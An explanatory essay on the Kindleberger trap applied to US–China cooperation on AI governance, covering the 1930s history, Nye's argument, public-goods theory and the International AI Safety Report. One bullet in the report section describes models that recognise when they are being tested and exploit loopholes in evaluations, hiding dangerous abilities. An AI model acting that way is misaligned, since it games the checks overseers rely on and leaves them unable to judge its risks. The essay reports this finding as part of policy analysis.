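# The Kindleberger trap in United States–China relations over AI governance

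## What Kindleberger and Nye argued

The Kindleberger trap is the danger that, while power shifts from one leading country to another, neither provides the public goods that every country depends on. The old leader can no longer provide them, or no longer wants to, and the rising one has not taken over that role.

The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "Kindleberger trap" in 2017, with the United States and China in mind. He named it after Charles Kindleberger (1910–2003), an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had blamed the length and depth of the Great Depression on a shortage of international public goods. Both men wrote chiefly about open markets, emergency credit and peacekeeping. In the governance of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), the candidates for such goods are independent scientific assessment, shared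 safety rules and tests, and warnings about serious incidents. Whether the trap describes what the United States and China have done about these depends first on what Kindleberger and Nye claimed and how well the claim fits the 1930s.

### The original case, 1929–39

Kindleberger published his account in 1973 as *The World in Depression, 1929–1939*. He had lived through the slump, and in 1947 he and two other young economists wrote a proposal for European recovery that grew into the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, traces the book's argument to both experiences, which had shown Kindleberger what happened when no country took charge and how much a dominant country could do when it tried.

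Kindleberger asked why the downturn of 1929 became so wide, so deep and so long. He argued that the world economy does not steady itself after a large shock, so some country has to steady it, partly at its own expense. Britain had done this until 1913 but no longer had the means after the First World War, and the United States, which did, held back. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, reprint his summary: "In 1929, the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't."

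Kindleberger described a stabiliser as having three jobs. It keeps its market open to distress goods, such as surplus copper, rubber or coffee that producers elsewhere must sell at almost any price when demand collapses. It makes long-term loans abroad and lends more when trade is bad, so that money keeps flowing. In a panic it discounts, giving out cash against sound debt that nobody else will buy, as a central bank does for commercial banks. Economists call whoever does this the lender of last resort. Basis Point Insight's *Prepare For The Global Euro* notes that Kindleberger also credited Britain with helping to coordinate exchange rates and economic policies through the rules of the gold standard.

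All three jobs went undone between 1929 and 1931. According to Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, American lending fluctuated instead of stabilising borrowers. The stock-market boom that began in 1928 drew in credit on which Germany, Australia and Argentina had relied, and new foreign bond issues fell to $80 million in the third quarter of 1929. They recovered to $430 million in the second quarter of 1930, but confidence did not return. In June 1930 President Hoover signed the Hawley-Smoot tariff over the protests of 1,028 economists, and more than forty countries retaliated. Kindleberger called the tariff a disaster once prices were spiralling downwards, though he thought it far-fetched to blame it for the crash.

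The lack of a lender of last resort mattered most in 1931. In May, a large bank failed in Vienna, a minor financial centre. German banks held deposits there, and London banks had lent to German firms. Investors could not tell which other banks were sound, so they began to withdraw their money from all of them. The panic spread to Berlin, then to London and New York. The Bank for International Settlements, a new institution for central banks, tried to assemble rescue loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank of England said that Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. On Kindleberger's account, the United States and France did not yet recognize any responsibility beyond their own borders. In September, Britain stopped exchanging pounds for gold.

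Two years later governments tried to repair the damage together at the London Monetary and Economic Conference, which ran from 12 June to 27 July 1933, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers, 1933, General, Volume I*. One proposal was for a few large countries to hold their currencies stable against one another. In early July President Franklin Roosevelt rejected the plan by cable, calling it a "specious fallacy" and telling the delegates that a sound domestic economy mattered more than the exchange rate. Morrison notes in *The London Monetary and Economic Conference of 1933* that the new administration wanted no foreign agreement that might endanger the New Deal. War debts made any bargain harder still, since interest on them had supplied almost 6 percent of US Treasury receipts in fiscal 1931 and voters expected the debtors to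 pay.

In the months before the conference, Poland, Belgium, Japan, Britain and the International Labor Office all put forward proposals. Kindleberger recalled that Washington ignored them as long as they amounted to suggestions that the United States spend its money. The lesson for small countries, which he called discouraging, was that good ideas were worth little without a powerful state behind them.

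### How Nye applied it to China

Nye, a Harvard professor and former assistant secretary of defense, took up the argument in *The Kindleberger Trap* (2017), as Donald Trump was preparing to take office for the first time. Nye writes that a national government can tax its citizens to pay for policing or clean air, but that no world government exists to do the same, so coalitions led by the largest powers supply what all countries need.

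Small states have little reason to help pay for a global public good. Their contributions are too small to change how much of it is provided, and they benefit whether they pay or not, so they ride free. A large state can see the effect of its own contribution and benefits noticeably from it. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and brings the world $100 billion in benefits, which countries receive in proportion to the size of their economies. A country with 1 percent of the world economy gains $1 billion, so it would lose $9 billion by paying for the programme alone. A country with 25 percent gains $25 billion, so it comes out $15 billion ahead even if it pays the entire cost. Leading is then in the large country's own interest, even if others ride free. If it declines to lead, the world gets too little of the good.

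Nye then asked what China would do as its power grew, and called its record mixed. China was the second-largest funder of UN peacekeeping and had taken part in UN work on Ebola and climate change. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2015 and which some had seen as a rival to the World Bank, followed international rules and cooperated with the World Bank. But Beijing had rejected a 2016 ruling by an arbitration court in The Hague against its claims in the South China Sea. Nye judged that China had so far tried to gain influence within the existing order rather than overthrow it. He worried that it might become a disruptive free rider if Trump's policy pressed and isolated it.

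Nye warned of a China that seems "too weak rather than too strong", by which he meant that it might fail to contribute, whatever its means. His China is in the position of the United States in the 1930s, which was rising and strong but unwilling, while Britain, the old leader, was weak. A failure to contribute can do as much harm as aggression because other countries have organised nothing to replace what is missing. It can do this harm without anyone intending it, as in the world depression that followed 1931.

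The better-known danger is the Thucydides trap, in which a rising power looks too strong and the established power's fear of it leads to war. It is named after the Greek historian who attributed the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases since 1500 in which an established power had confronted a rising one, and found that 12 had ended in a major war. Nye disputed the count because it is unclear what makes a single case. For example, Britain let Prussia build a German empire in the nineteenth century and fought Germany half a century later, which could be one case or two. He still kept the metaphor as a caution, calling it "an important warning" in *The Rise of China* (Nye 2020). The two traps favor different policies. Fear of a strong China is a reason to contain and exclude it, but an excluded China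 has less reason to contribute to anything it shares with other countries.

### Nye's own doubt

In the same year, Nye wrote a longer article for Peking University's annual strategy review, *American Leadership and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, in which he was less worried about China. He described the fear that China will pass the United States in power and then refuse to support an order it did not help to create. He called this fear the Kindleberger trap, but wrote that it "overstates the 'not invented here' problem". Nye therefore doubted the most obvious application of the term within months of making it famous.

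Most of Nye's evidence came from the January list. China had accepted World Trade Organization rulings against it and had gained voting rights and a senior post at the International Monetary Fund. In 2015 it had joined the United States in working out norms for cyber conflict and for dealing with climate change. The South China Sea ruling remained troubling, but Nye pointed out that the United States had also picked and chosen among its legal obligations, as when it mined Nicaraguan harbours in the 1980s.

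This record is good evidence that China did not want to wreck institutions from which it gained, but weaker evidence that it would bear a leader's share of the costs. The UN assesses peacekeeping dues largely by national income, so China's high place among the funders reflects the size of its economy at least as much as a decision to lead. Voting rights and a veto are benefits that China receives. The infrastructure bank comes closest to what Kindleberger had in mind, since China founded it and provided the largest share of its capital.

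Nye's second reason for calm was that he did not expect China to overtake the United States soon. He compared an American economy of $20 trillion with a Chinese one of $11 trillion, and American military spending was four times China's. On that view, the main concern was that the United States might keep its resources but choose not to use them, as it had between the wars. As a small example, he cited Congress's five-year delay of a promised transfer of voting shares at the International Monetary Fund from Europe to China, although the transfer would have cost the United States almost nothing. He concluded that populist politics at home might threaten American provision of global public goods more than China's rise did.

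That conclusion differs from Kindleberger's account, in which the old leader was unable to lead and the rising power was unwilling. Nye was now describing an established leader that was still able but might become unwilling, and a rising power that was fairly cooperative but not yet ready to take over. The same shortage of global public goods could result, but the remedy would depend more on Washington than on Beijing. In *Importance of skilled leadership*, Nye (2019) rejected the prediction of war between the two countries and left open whether they would cooperate in producing global public goods.

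### The historians' dispute

Many scholars dispute Kindleberger's reading of the 1930s, which the discussion so far has taken as given. His book gave rise to what political scientists call hegemonic stability theory, the claim that an international economy is stable only when one country, the hegemon, is far more powerful than the rest. The most damaging historical criticism came from Barry Eichengreen, an economist who had attended Kindleberger's lectures. He argued that the gold standard spread the slump and that governments failed to cooperate.

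Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. A central bank that was losing gold had to raise interest rates to attract it back, even in a depression, and could not freely create money to rescue its banks. Eichengreen argues in *Golden Fetters* that this mechanism carried the American downturn to other countries and kept their governments from fighting it. The system had worked tolerably well before 1914 because investors trusted the promise and central banks helped one another in emergencies, but the First World War damaged both that trust and that cooperation.

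Afterward, central banks competed for gold. Each raised its interest rate to attract gold from the others, but the increases cancelled out and credit became more expensive everywhere. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, reports that France's share of the world's gold reserves rose from 13 to 28 percent between 1928 and 1932, and that by the end of 1932 France and the United States together held nearly 63 percent of the gold in central banks.

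He also doubted that Britain had ever been the lone stabiliser Kindleberger described. London had serious rivals in Paris and Berlin, as *Golden Fetters* points out, and in the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907 the Bank of England was better placed to borrow than to lend. In 1931 a coalition of creditors lent countries under pressure about $1 billion in all, roughly a tenth of the world's short-term international debt, and Britain raised $650 million in New York and Paris with little delay. A much larger loan might have ended the run on the pound if it was mere panic, but if the pound's troubles lay deeper, no lender could have done more than postpone its fall.

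Eichengreen's 1987 paper contains a small model that raises another problem for the theory. Two countries share the world's output, the smaller with a fraction *s* and the larger with 1 − *s*. Either can take output *g* from the other by devaluing its currency. Each devaluation also damages monetary stability, causing the world a loss *c* that the two countries bear in proportion to their size. If the large country will not respond, the small one gains by devaluing whenever *g* > *sc*. The large country gains by retaliating only when *g* > (1 − *s*)*c*.

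If *c* is 10 and *g* is 3, a country with a tenth of world output loses 1 and gains 3 by devaluing, so it devalues. Its large neighbour would lose 9 to recover 3 by retaliating, so it does nothing. Between two equal countries, devaluing loses 5 and gains 3, so neither does it. Even if *g* rises to 6, neither devalues, because each knows the other would retaliate. A dominant country therefore keeps the rules itself but fails to make smaller ones keep them, and a world of equals is more stable. This result applies only to discipline, however, whereas Kindleberger's stabiliser holds the system together mainly by paying.

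Kindleberger's defenders can reply that cooperation needs somebody to call the meeting, put money in first and accept that others will contribute less, and that in 1931 the two countries with most of the gold held back. Eichengreen's figures on gold support this argument about as well as they support his own. He conceded much of the point in 1987, when he wrote that the best evidence for the importance of a leader was what happened without one between the wars. A quarter of a century later, Eichengreen and DeLong counted the need for a leader among the three lasting lessons of Kindleberger's book and applied it to the euro crisis, in which they saw Germany as the country that could act but would not.

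The dispute weakens one of the standard examples. If countries could recover only after they had left the gold standard, as Eichengreen argues, then Roosevelt's refusal to fix the dollar in 1933 may have helped the American economy, and the stable exchange rates he declined to provide were of doubtful benefit at the time. The 1931 crisis is a stronger example, because a bank panic that nobody stops hurts every country it reaches.

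Theorists have also narrowed the claim. The political scientist Robert Keohane, who gave the theory its name, pointed out that nothing in its logic requires the leader to be a single state. A few countries can lead together if each makes its contribution depend on the others'. Cohen concludes that the crude version, in which one dominant power is both necessary and sufficient for stability, fails both historically and logically. The more modest claim that survives is that one country or a small group with enough at stake has to carry the burden. On this reading, the lack of a single leader does not prove that there is a trap, and one has to check whether a group has stepped in.

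Kindleberger's record as a forecaster is another reason to check his argument. In 1988 he saw the United States as "a faltering leader with no heir apparent", with Japan and West Germany unwilling to succeed it. In the next decade the United States had its longest peacetime economic expansion up to that time, and talk of American decline faded.

At the end of his 1973 book, Kindleberger described several possible futures. In the bad ones, the United States and Europe competed for leadership, or one was unable to lead and the other unwilling, or each kept a veto over the other's schemes without offering any of its own. In the good ones, American leadership revived, or Europe took over, or countries gave up some economic sovereignty to international institutions with real authority. He found this last outcome more attractive than leadership by either power, but perhaps the least likely because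 it was difficult.

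## Which parts of AI governance are global public goods

The Kindleberger trap can arise only for goods that a country can enjoy without helping to provide them. A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable if nobody can keep others from using it. A public good has both properties, and a global public good has them for all countries. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the report, whose sixteen authors include researchers at Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

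A club good is also non-rival, but the club can exclude outsiders. Academic journals and satellite networks are examples, because a new subscriber takes nothing from existing ones and people who do not pay get no access. A club can therefore charge for what it provides, while the provider of a public good cannot, which is why Nye's small states could free-ride. Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little AI safety for the same reason, since a company pays the full cost of its precautions but receives only a small part of the benefit.

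Much of what AI governance produces is information, and whether that information is a public good or a club good is a political choice. A government supplies a public good if it publishes a finding about a dangerous model, and a club good if it sends the finding only to three allies.

### Sorting the candidates

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safe AI, which is an outcome, from the tools used to achieve it. The outcome is a global public good on any definition. If no AI system ever helps anyone start a pandemic, every country benefits, including those that did nothing to prevent one. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 wrote that the worldwide risks make it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good", in a statement quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They were referring to the outcome. Governments cannot buy that outcome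 directly, so they pay for tools, some of which are rival or excludable.

Among the tools of AI governance, scientific assessment is the clearest public good. It provides governments with a regular, independent review of what is known about AI's abilities and risks. Any government can download a published review, which remains just as useful however many governments use it. The evidence behind the review is less accessible, because AI companies can withhold test results and incident records from the reviewers.

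Safety research is more mixed. Its findings are non-rival, but the computing power, money and skilled people needed to produce them are scarce. A company or state can also keep a method secret, at least for a while, and may have a strong reason to do so, because research that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too. For example, a technique for seeing how a model reaches its answers can help engineers both catch dangerous behaviour and build a stronger model, so a government that publishes it gives its rivals both benefits.

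Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think some work can avoid it, such as testing protocols, incident response procedures, tools that detect harmful output, and shutdown mechanisms. Improvements in general reliability are harder to separate from capability, as is much of alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals people intend. Rivals could plausibly share the separable work, while the rest will tend to stay inside companies and alliances. The overlap also encourages "safety-washing", the report's term for developers describing capability gains as safety advances.

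The text of shared rules is a public good because anyone may copy it. But most of the benefit comes from using the rules, and developers can move to places with looser ones, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". A developer who knows the questions on a shared test can train a model to pass it, so testers have good reason to keep some of their material secret. A test may therefore work better as a club good than as a public good.

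Warnings about incidents can also be either public goods or club goods. A published alert about a dangerous flaw helps everyone, though it may also help attackers. A private notice from Washington to Beijing is a club good with two members, and other countries benefit only if the two governments contain the danger. Speed matters in both cases. An article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, proposes a reporting window of about 72 hours, in line with practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health.

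The last candidate is restraint in development, which means not building or releasing a model whose dangers its makers cannot control. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to discuss one version of it in their September talks. Restraint also protects countries that show none, so it is non-excludable. Its financial cost is small compared with the advantage a country may lose to a rival that carries on.

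### Doubts about the label

Blomquist and colleagues also give reasons to be wary of calling AI safety a global public good. One is that the label may spread responsibility too widely. The few companies and states that build frontier AI can do the most to make it safe, and it is harder to blame them for neglecting safety if it becomes everybody's duty.

Another doubt concerns fairness. Poorer countries may fear that safety requirements will delay their access to AI, much as they feared that emissions limits would hold back their industries. The UN climate convention addressed that fear with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Blomquist and colleagues also cite critics of climate diplomacy who see the language of global public goods as a cover for rules written by the strongest states. Companies might object too, and may invest less in safety if governments expect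 them to give away every safety advance they have paid for.

These objections matter more for some goods than for others. The objection about investment applies to research that companies fund, but hardly to a scientific review that governments and universities can pay for. The objection about fairness concerns who should pay and who should have a say, not whether the good is public. The objection about responsibility is the most serious for a study of the Kindleberger trap, because it is easy to complain of a "leadership vacuum" without saying who should have acted. Kindleberger avoided this by naming the countries that could have acted and asking why each had not.

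The report also notes that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with local or national rules, often after an accident, and that international standards came later. The United States, for example, tightened its nuclear rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and those improvements eventually influenced international standards. A country can therefore contribute to a global public good before any global institution for it exists.

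### Earlier uses of the trap in writing on AI

Orange Pill Wiki's *Kindleberger Trap* applies Nye's idea directly to AI governance. It argues that the United States drives the development of AI but declines to lead in governing it, while China builds its own parallel infrastructure. The source is weak, because the wiki accompanies a book by Edo Segal and is on a site that credits part of its content to an AI model.

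Other writers connect AI and the trap more loosely. INSEAD Knowledge's *The AI Race Through a Geopolitical Lens* describes the contest over chips, data centres and models and then introduces the trap, but the public goods it lists are the trading and monetary systems, peacekeeping and freedom of navigation. Brookings' *Global economic governance* (2026) applies the trap to the world economy. It describes a possible way out, in which groups of countries cooperate without waiting for the major powers, and names AI governance as one field where they can do so.

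These writers disagree about whether China is unwilling to lead, unable to, or both. INSEAD Knowledge describes the trap as an emerging power's unwillingness to lead. The Japanese research institute RIETI wrote in 2025 that China still lacked the strength to replace the United States, and Brookings calls China "both unable and unwilling". Their evidence comes mainly from trade, finance and security, so it does not settle the question for AI. A country can have the experts and access to evidence that a scientific assessment requires without having a reserve currency or a worldwide navy.

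Better relations between the two powers would not necessarily secure global public goods. *The US, China and the Kindleberger Trap* (Buti and Bertoldi, 2026), written after the Beijing summit of May 2026, says that Washington and Beijing might avoid war by managing the world together and still leave its public goods unsupplied. It does not discuss AI. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expects American hostility to global AI governance to increase China's influence in international organisations. He adds that the organisations themselves may lose influence, which would make China's leadership of them less important.

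Chinese authors also use the language of public goods, though often for something else. Zhang Dongdong (2024), in *The Three Global Initiatives and a New Approach to Global AI Governance*, applies the term to Beijing's initiatives on development, security and civilisation, and argues that they can make up for deficits in AI governance in those areas. The *Global AI Governance Index* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, takes its epigraph from Xi Jinping's remark that AI can be an international public good that benefits humanity. A Chinese report released at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024 is closer to the present subject because, according to Blomquist and colleagues, it treated the ability to govern AI, including its safety, as a shared resource.

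Whether an initiative supplies a public good depends on what its proposals deliver. AI is excludable whenever a company keeps its model private or a government restricts exports. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, come closer to being public goods, and they may be worth more to a poor country than any safety report. Publishing a model, however, spreads its abilities without in itself assessing or containing the risks, so it does not replace the five goods sorted above.

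Two other Chinese scholars, writing about the rivalry itself, give the two powers reasons to cooperate. Cai Cuihong, in *Beyond the "Thucydides Trap"?*, finds that AI sharpens competition over technology and standards but also binds the rivals together through supply chains, common risks and cross-border technical communities. Cai calls this "symbiotic competition". Xiao Qian (2026), in *China and the United States Should Jointly Advance AI Safety*, argues that continued dialogue is a strategic necessity because the risks of frontier models cross borders. Both leave open which country should bear the burden of providing public goods, and whether one could provide them alone if the other refused.

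### When one country is enough

The answer depends on how separate contributions add up. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from a public good that it will provide it even if it has to pay the whole cost. The large country Nye describes is a member of this kind.

Olson's reasoning works best for a good that one capable provider can supply for everyone. Economists call this a "best-shot" good, a term that Jack Hirshleifer introduced in 1983 together with "weakest-link". The early internet was close to a best-shot good. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, recounts how an American defence agency set the research agenda and federal agencies defined the protocols, which other countries could later adopt without having shared the original cost.

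Such a good can disappear even if no country becomes poorer or more hostile. Suppose, as an invented example, that a scientific assessment costs 10 and one country can fund it alone. The assessment is worth 12 to the United States, 4 to China and 7 to all other countries combined. The United States gains 2 by paying the whole bill, so it pays, and the others benefit without paying.

Now suppose that the benefits shift to 8 for the United States, 8 for China and 7 for the others. The total is still 23, more than twice the cost of 10, but nobody will pay alone, because either power would lose 2 and the other countries would lose 3. Any two of the three could still gain by sharing the cost. If the United States and China paid 5 each, each would come out 3 ahead. But each would gain 8 if the other two paid instead. All three therefore have a reason to wait, and if they all wait, nobody provides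 the good.

If the United States refuses to pay in the same example, China and the other countries would have to cover the full cost of 10 themselves. Before the shift, they gain 11 together, which leaves them only 1 to divide. After the shift, they gain 15, which leaves 5. As benefits spread more evenly, a lone leader becomes less likely, but a coalition can more easily manage without any particular country. However, the "others" in the example are many governments, and they would first have to agree on how to split their share.

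### When both powers are needed

Hirshleifer illustrated a weakest-link good with an island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so a landowner who builds higher than the neighbours gains nothing. The economist Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). His example of a weakest-link good was the eradication of smallpox, which threatened every country until the last one had eliminated it.

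A second invented example applies this to two powers that each decide how much effort to put into restraint. For each side,

payoff = 3 × the lower of the two efforts − its own effort.

If one side makes an effort of 5 and the other an effort of 2, each receives a benefit of 6, based on the lower effort. Subtracting each side's effort from its benefit leaves the side that tried harder with 1 and the other with 4. If both make an effort of 5, each receives a benefit of 15 and ends up with 10.

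Free riding does not benefit either side here. The side at 2 would raise its payoff from 4 to 10 by matching its partner. But the side at 5 cannot improve the result by trying harder, and if it expects the other to stay at 2, it does best to drop to 2 as well, which raises its payoff from 1 to 4. So the outcome depends on how much each side trusts the other. Suppose a side must choose between 5 and 2 without knowing what the other will do, and let *p* be the chance that the other chooses 5. Choosing 5 yields 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and choosing 2 yields 4 for certain, so choosing 5 is better only if *p* is greater than one third.

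Real restraint is harder than this, because the side that does less may also gain an advantage. If both start at 5 and one cuts its effort to 4, its payoff falls from 10 to 8. If the cut also brings a military or commercial lead worth more than 2, cutting becomes attractive whatever the other side does. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side follows its own interest and both end up worse off. Blomquist and colleagues likewise write that states may hesitate to invest in safety if they expect competitors to spend on offensive AI instead.

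A rich country can sometimes strengthen a weak link by paying for it, as when it funds vaccination in a poor country. Such payments would achieve little between the United States and China, because each can afford its own effort. Each would instead need evidence that the other was holding back. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) points out that neither country benefits from a race in which a model from either one could cause a catastrophe.

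The candidates for public goods in AI governance differ in how far one country can supply them:

| Good | What sets the level of supply | What one country can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | The best available review | Pay for all of it |
| Safety research | The best discovery that somebody shares | Make the discovery and publish it |
| Shared rules and tests | The quality of the draft, then how widely countries apply it | Write them, but not enforce them abroad |
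| Two-way incident warnings | The less forthcoming side | Warn others of its own incidents |
| Restraint in development | The least restrained developer | Hold back its own developers |

Scientific assessment fits the classic trap well. One country could pay for it or several could share the cost, and if nobody does, all of them lose a good worth more than its price. The source of the money also matters, because officials in Beijing or Washington may distrust a review that the other government has paid for. A broad group of authors and funders may therefore make an assessment more useful, even when one government could afford it alone.

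Two-way warning and restraint need both powers, however much a leader is willing to contribute. The United States can report an accident in an American laboratory, but it can warn of accidents in Chinese laboratories only if its spies discover them. Restraint depends slightly less on both powers, because a country whose models are well ahead can delay some dangers by pausing alone, though only while its lead lasts. Barrett put mutual restraint in its own category because states supply it by refraining from something. When mutual restraint is missing, the lack of a leader may have little to do with it.

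### The four questions

A fair test of the trap has to allow for these differences. For each good, it asks:

1. **Who could pay?** Payment includes expertise, access to evidence and political effort as well as money. A country that lacks the means has not refused to lead, and for a weakest-link good even a willing country may be unable to supply the whole.

2. **What did the United States do?** Funding, staff, data and lasting membership count for more than speeches, and so do their withdrawal and attempts to stop others from contributing.

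3. **What did China do?** The same standard applies. An offer of models or training is a contribution to development, and it counts towards safety only if it also helps countries to assess or reduce the risks.

4. **Who else supplied the good, and what is still missing?** Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that attention to the two powers hides a network of other forums that is already taking shape. The London think tank Chatham House, by contrast, judged that no multilateral or regional body had yet delivered substantial progress on global AI governance. A new forum may be a real step towards a public good, but governments still need the assessment, rule or warning that it was meant to provide.

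## The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific assessment that reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what dangers it poses and how developers and governments can reduce them. Britain pays for it, a scientist in Montreal chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. By December 2026 it had appeared in two full editions. China took part in both, but the United States withheld its support from the second. The Kindleberger trap would be a natural explanation if both countries had declined to pay for a scientific assessment of AI and none existed, but the report provides one.

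### How experts write the report

The report began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), 29 countries and the European Union agreed there to support an independent review of the science of frontier AI. The United States and China were among them. The writers were to summarise existing research rather than produce new material, and to make no policy recommendations. Britain appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, to chair the work, and promised to run the secretariat.

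The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedure in February 2024. Each government that attended the summit, and the United Nations, could nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio chooses the writers and senior advisers and decides what the report covers. The panel comments on drafts. The secretariat collects the comments and works with Bengio to find wording that everyone accepts. If they fail, Bengio decides. A panel member who still objects to the near-final text can ask for a note of dissent in a footnote or an appendix.

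No government therefore has a veto. The UK government's announcement of the first edition, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, named the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the inspiration. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, which commits them to the findings and also lets them bargain over the wording. Bengio's panel, by contrast, only advises. A country that backs the AI report keeps a nominee on the panel and lets the report name it as a participant without accepting any particular finding.

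More than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, to 24 senior advisers, to civil society organisations and to 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the secretariat's named staff worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and five at Mila, the Montreal AI research institute with which Bengio is affiliated.

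Two British government contracts with Mila give an idea of the report's cost. The first, for the interim report and the first full edition, was worth £200,000, according to DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a notice from the purchasing office of two British ministries. The second, for the 2026 edition, was worth £720,000 and ran from June 2025 to March 2026. Officials awarded both without competition because they judged that no other organisation could do the work. The money pays Mila to recruit and employ writers, editors and designers, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), the British science ministry's notice for the second contract.

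The full cost is higher than the combined £920,000, which does not appear to cover the salaries of the British officials in the secretariat or the time of panel members and outside reviewers. Even a total several times as large would be trivial for either the United States or China.

### Editions and findings

Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition on 29 January 2025, before a summit in Paris. Because AI was changing quickly, the team issued two shorter updates before the next full edition. The first, which the Australian government republished as *First key update* (2025), appeared in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, in November, covered safeguards. The number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, according to AAP's *Second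 Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice.

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. Its writers narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio explained that a careful review was especially useful for frontier risks because the evidence on them was the most uncertain. He added that a narrower report would complement the broader work of the UN's scientific panel, which he also co-chairs, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

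The 2026 edition addresses what its writers call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Its findings on three frontier risks show what kind of help it offers:

- **Biological weapons.** In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The tests did not show that a novice could succeed.
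- **Cyberattacks.** Malicious actors, including groups associated with states, were using AI tools in real operations. Much of this evidence came from security analyses by AI companies.
- **Unreliable tests.** Models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model could therefore have a dangerous ability that testers missed before its release.

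A government could find most of the underlying studies itself, but the report saves it that work and assesses how strong the evidence is, with authors whom no single company employs. These assessments go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By December the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

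### What the United States and China contributed

At the start, in February 2024, the United States nominated Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, to the report's expert panel, and China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to The Independent's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*. When the first full edition appeared in January 2025, Britain could still describe it as mandated by both countries.

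The United States still had a nominee on the panel months after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The panel list of 4 July 2025, in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, included Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department. Seven months later, the 2026 edition listed the same countries except the United States.

Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the 2026 edition. American officials had commented on earlier drafts, he said, but would not sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment, and the government's reason remains unclear. It may have objected to something in the text, or it may have wanted to avoid another international commitment, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The timing supports the second explanation, but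 the officials' work on the drafts suggests that they had not initially ruled out support.

The report lost little of the American expertise it relied on when the US government withdrew its nominee and its name, because American scientists and companies stayed involved. At least ten of the 2026 edition's writers worked at American universities or think tanks, among them Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Several of the senior advisers were also American academics, and the largest American AI companies reviewed the draft.

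China's part was steadier but also modest. It had a nominee on the panel for the interim report and both full editions. In 2026, two of the 24 senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and one writer, Kwan Yee Ng, was from Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing. No Chinese AI developer was among the 18 companies that reviewed the draft, although Chinese companies were building some of the most capable models outside the United States.

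China also does not appear to have offered to provide money or host the secretariat. It behaved as a cooperative member of a project that another country led, much as Nye had described its conduct in older institutions. Nominating someone to give non-binding technical advice requires very little of a government, so China's participation is weak evidence that it would pay for an assessment if Britain stopped.

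### What the writers cannot see

A review of existing research is limited by the research available to its writers. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, which summarizes the 2026 edition, notes that developers keep important information about their models private. Companies may also use a new model internally for some time before releasing it, and outsiders can publish few independent studies of it during that time.

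Without access to such models, Bengio's team cannot check a company's claim that a new system is safe, or tell governments how far the strongest internal systems are ahead of the public ones. It cannot warn of a dangerous ability before release unless the company or an outside tester has already disclosed it. More money for writers would not solve this, and even with access the team would need a new mandate, because the Bletchley terms limit it to summarising others' research.

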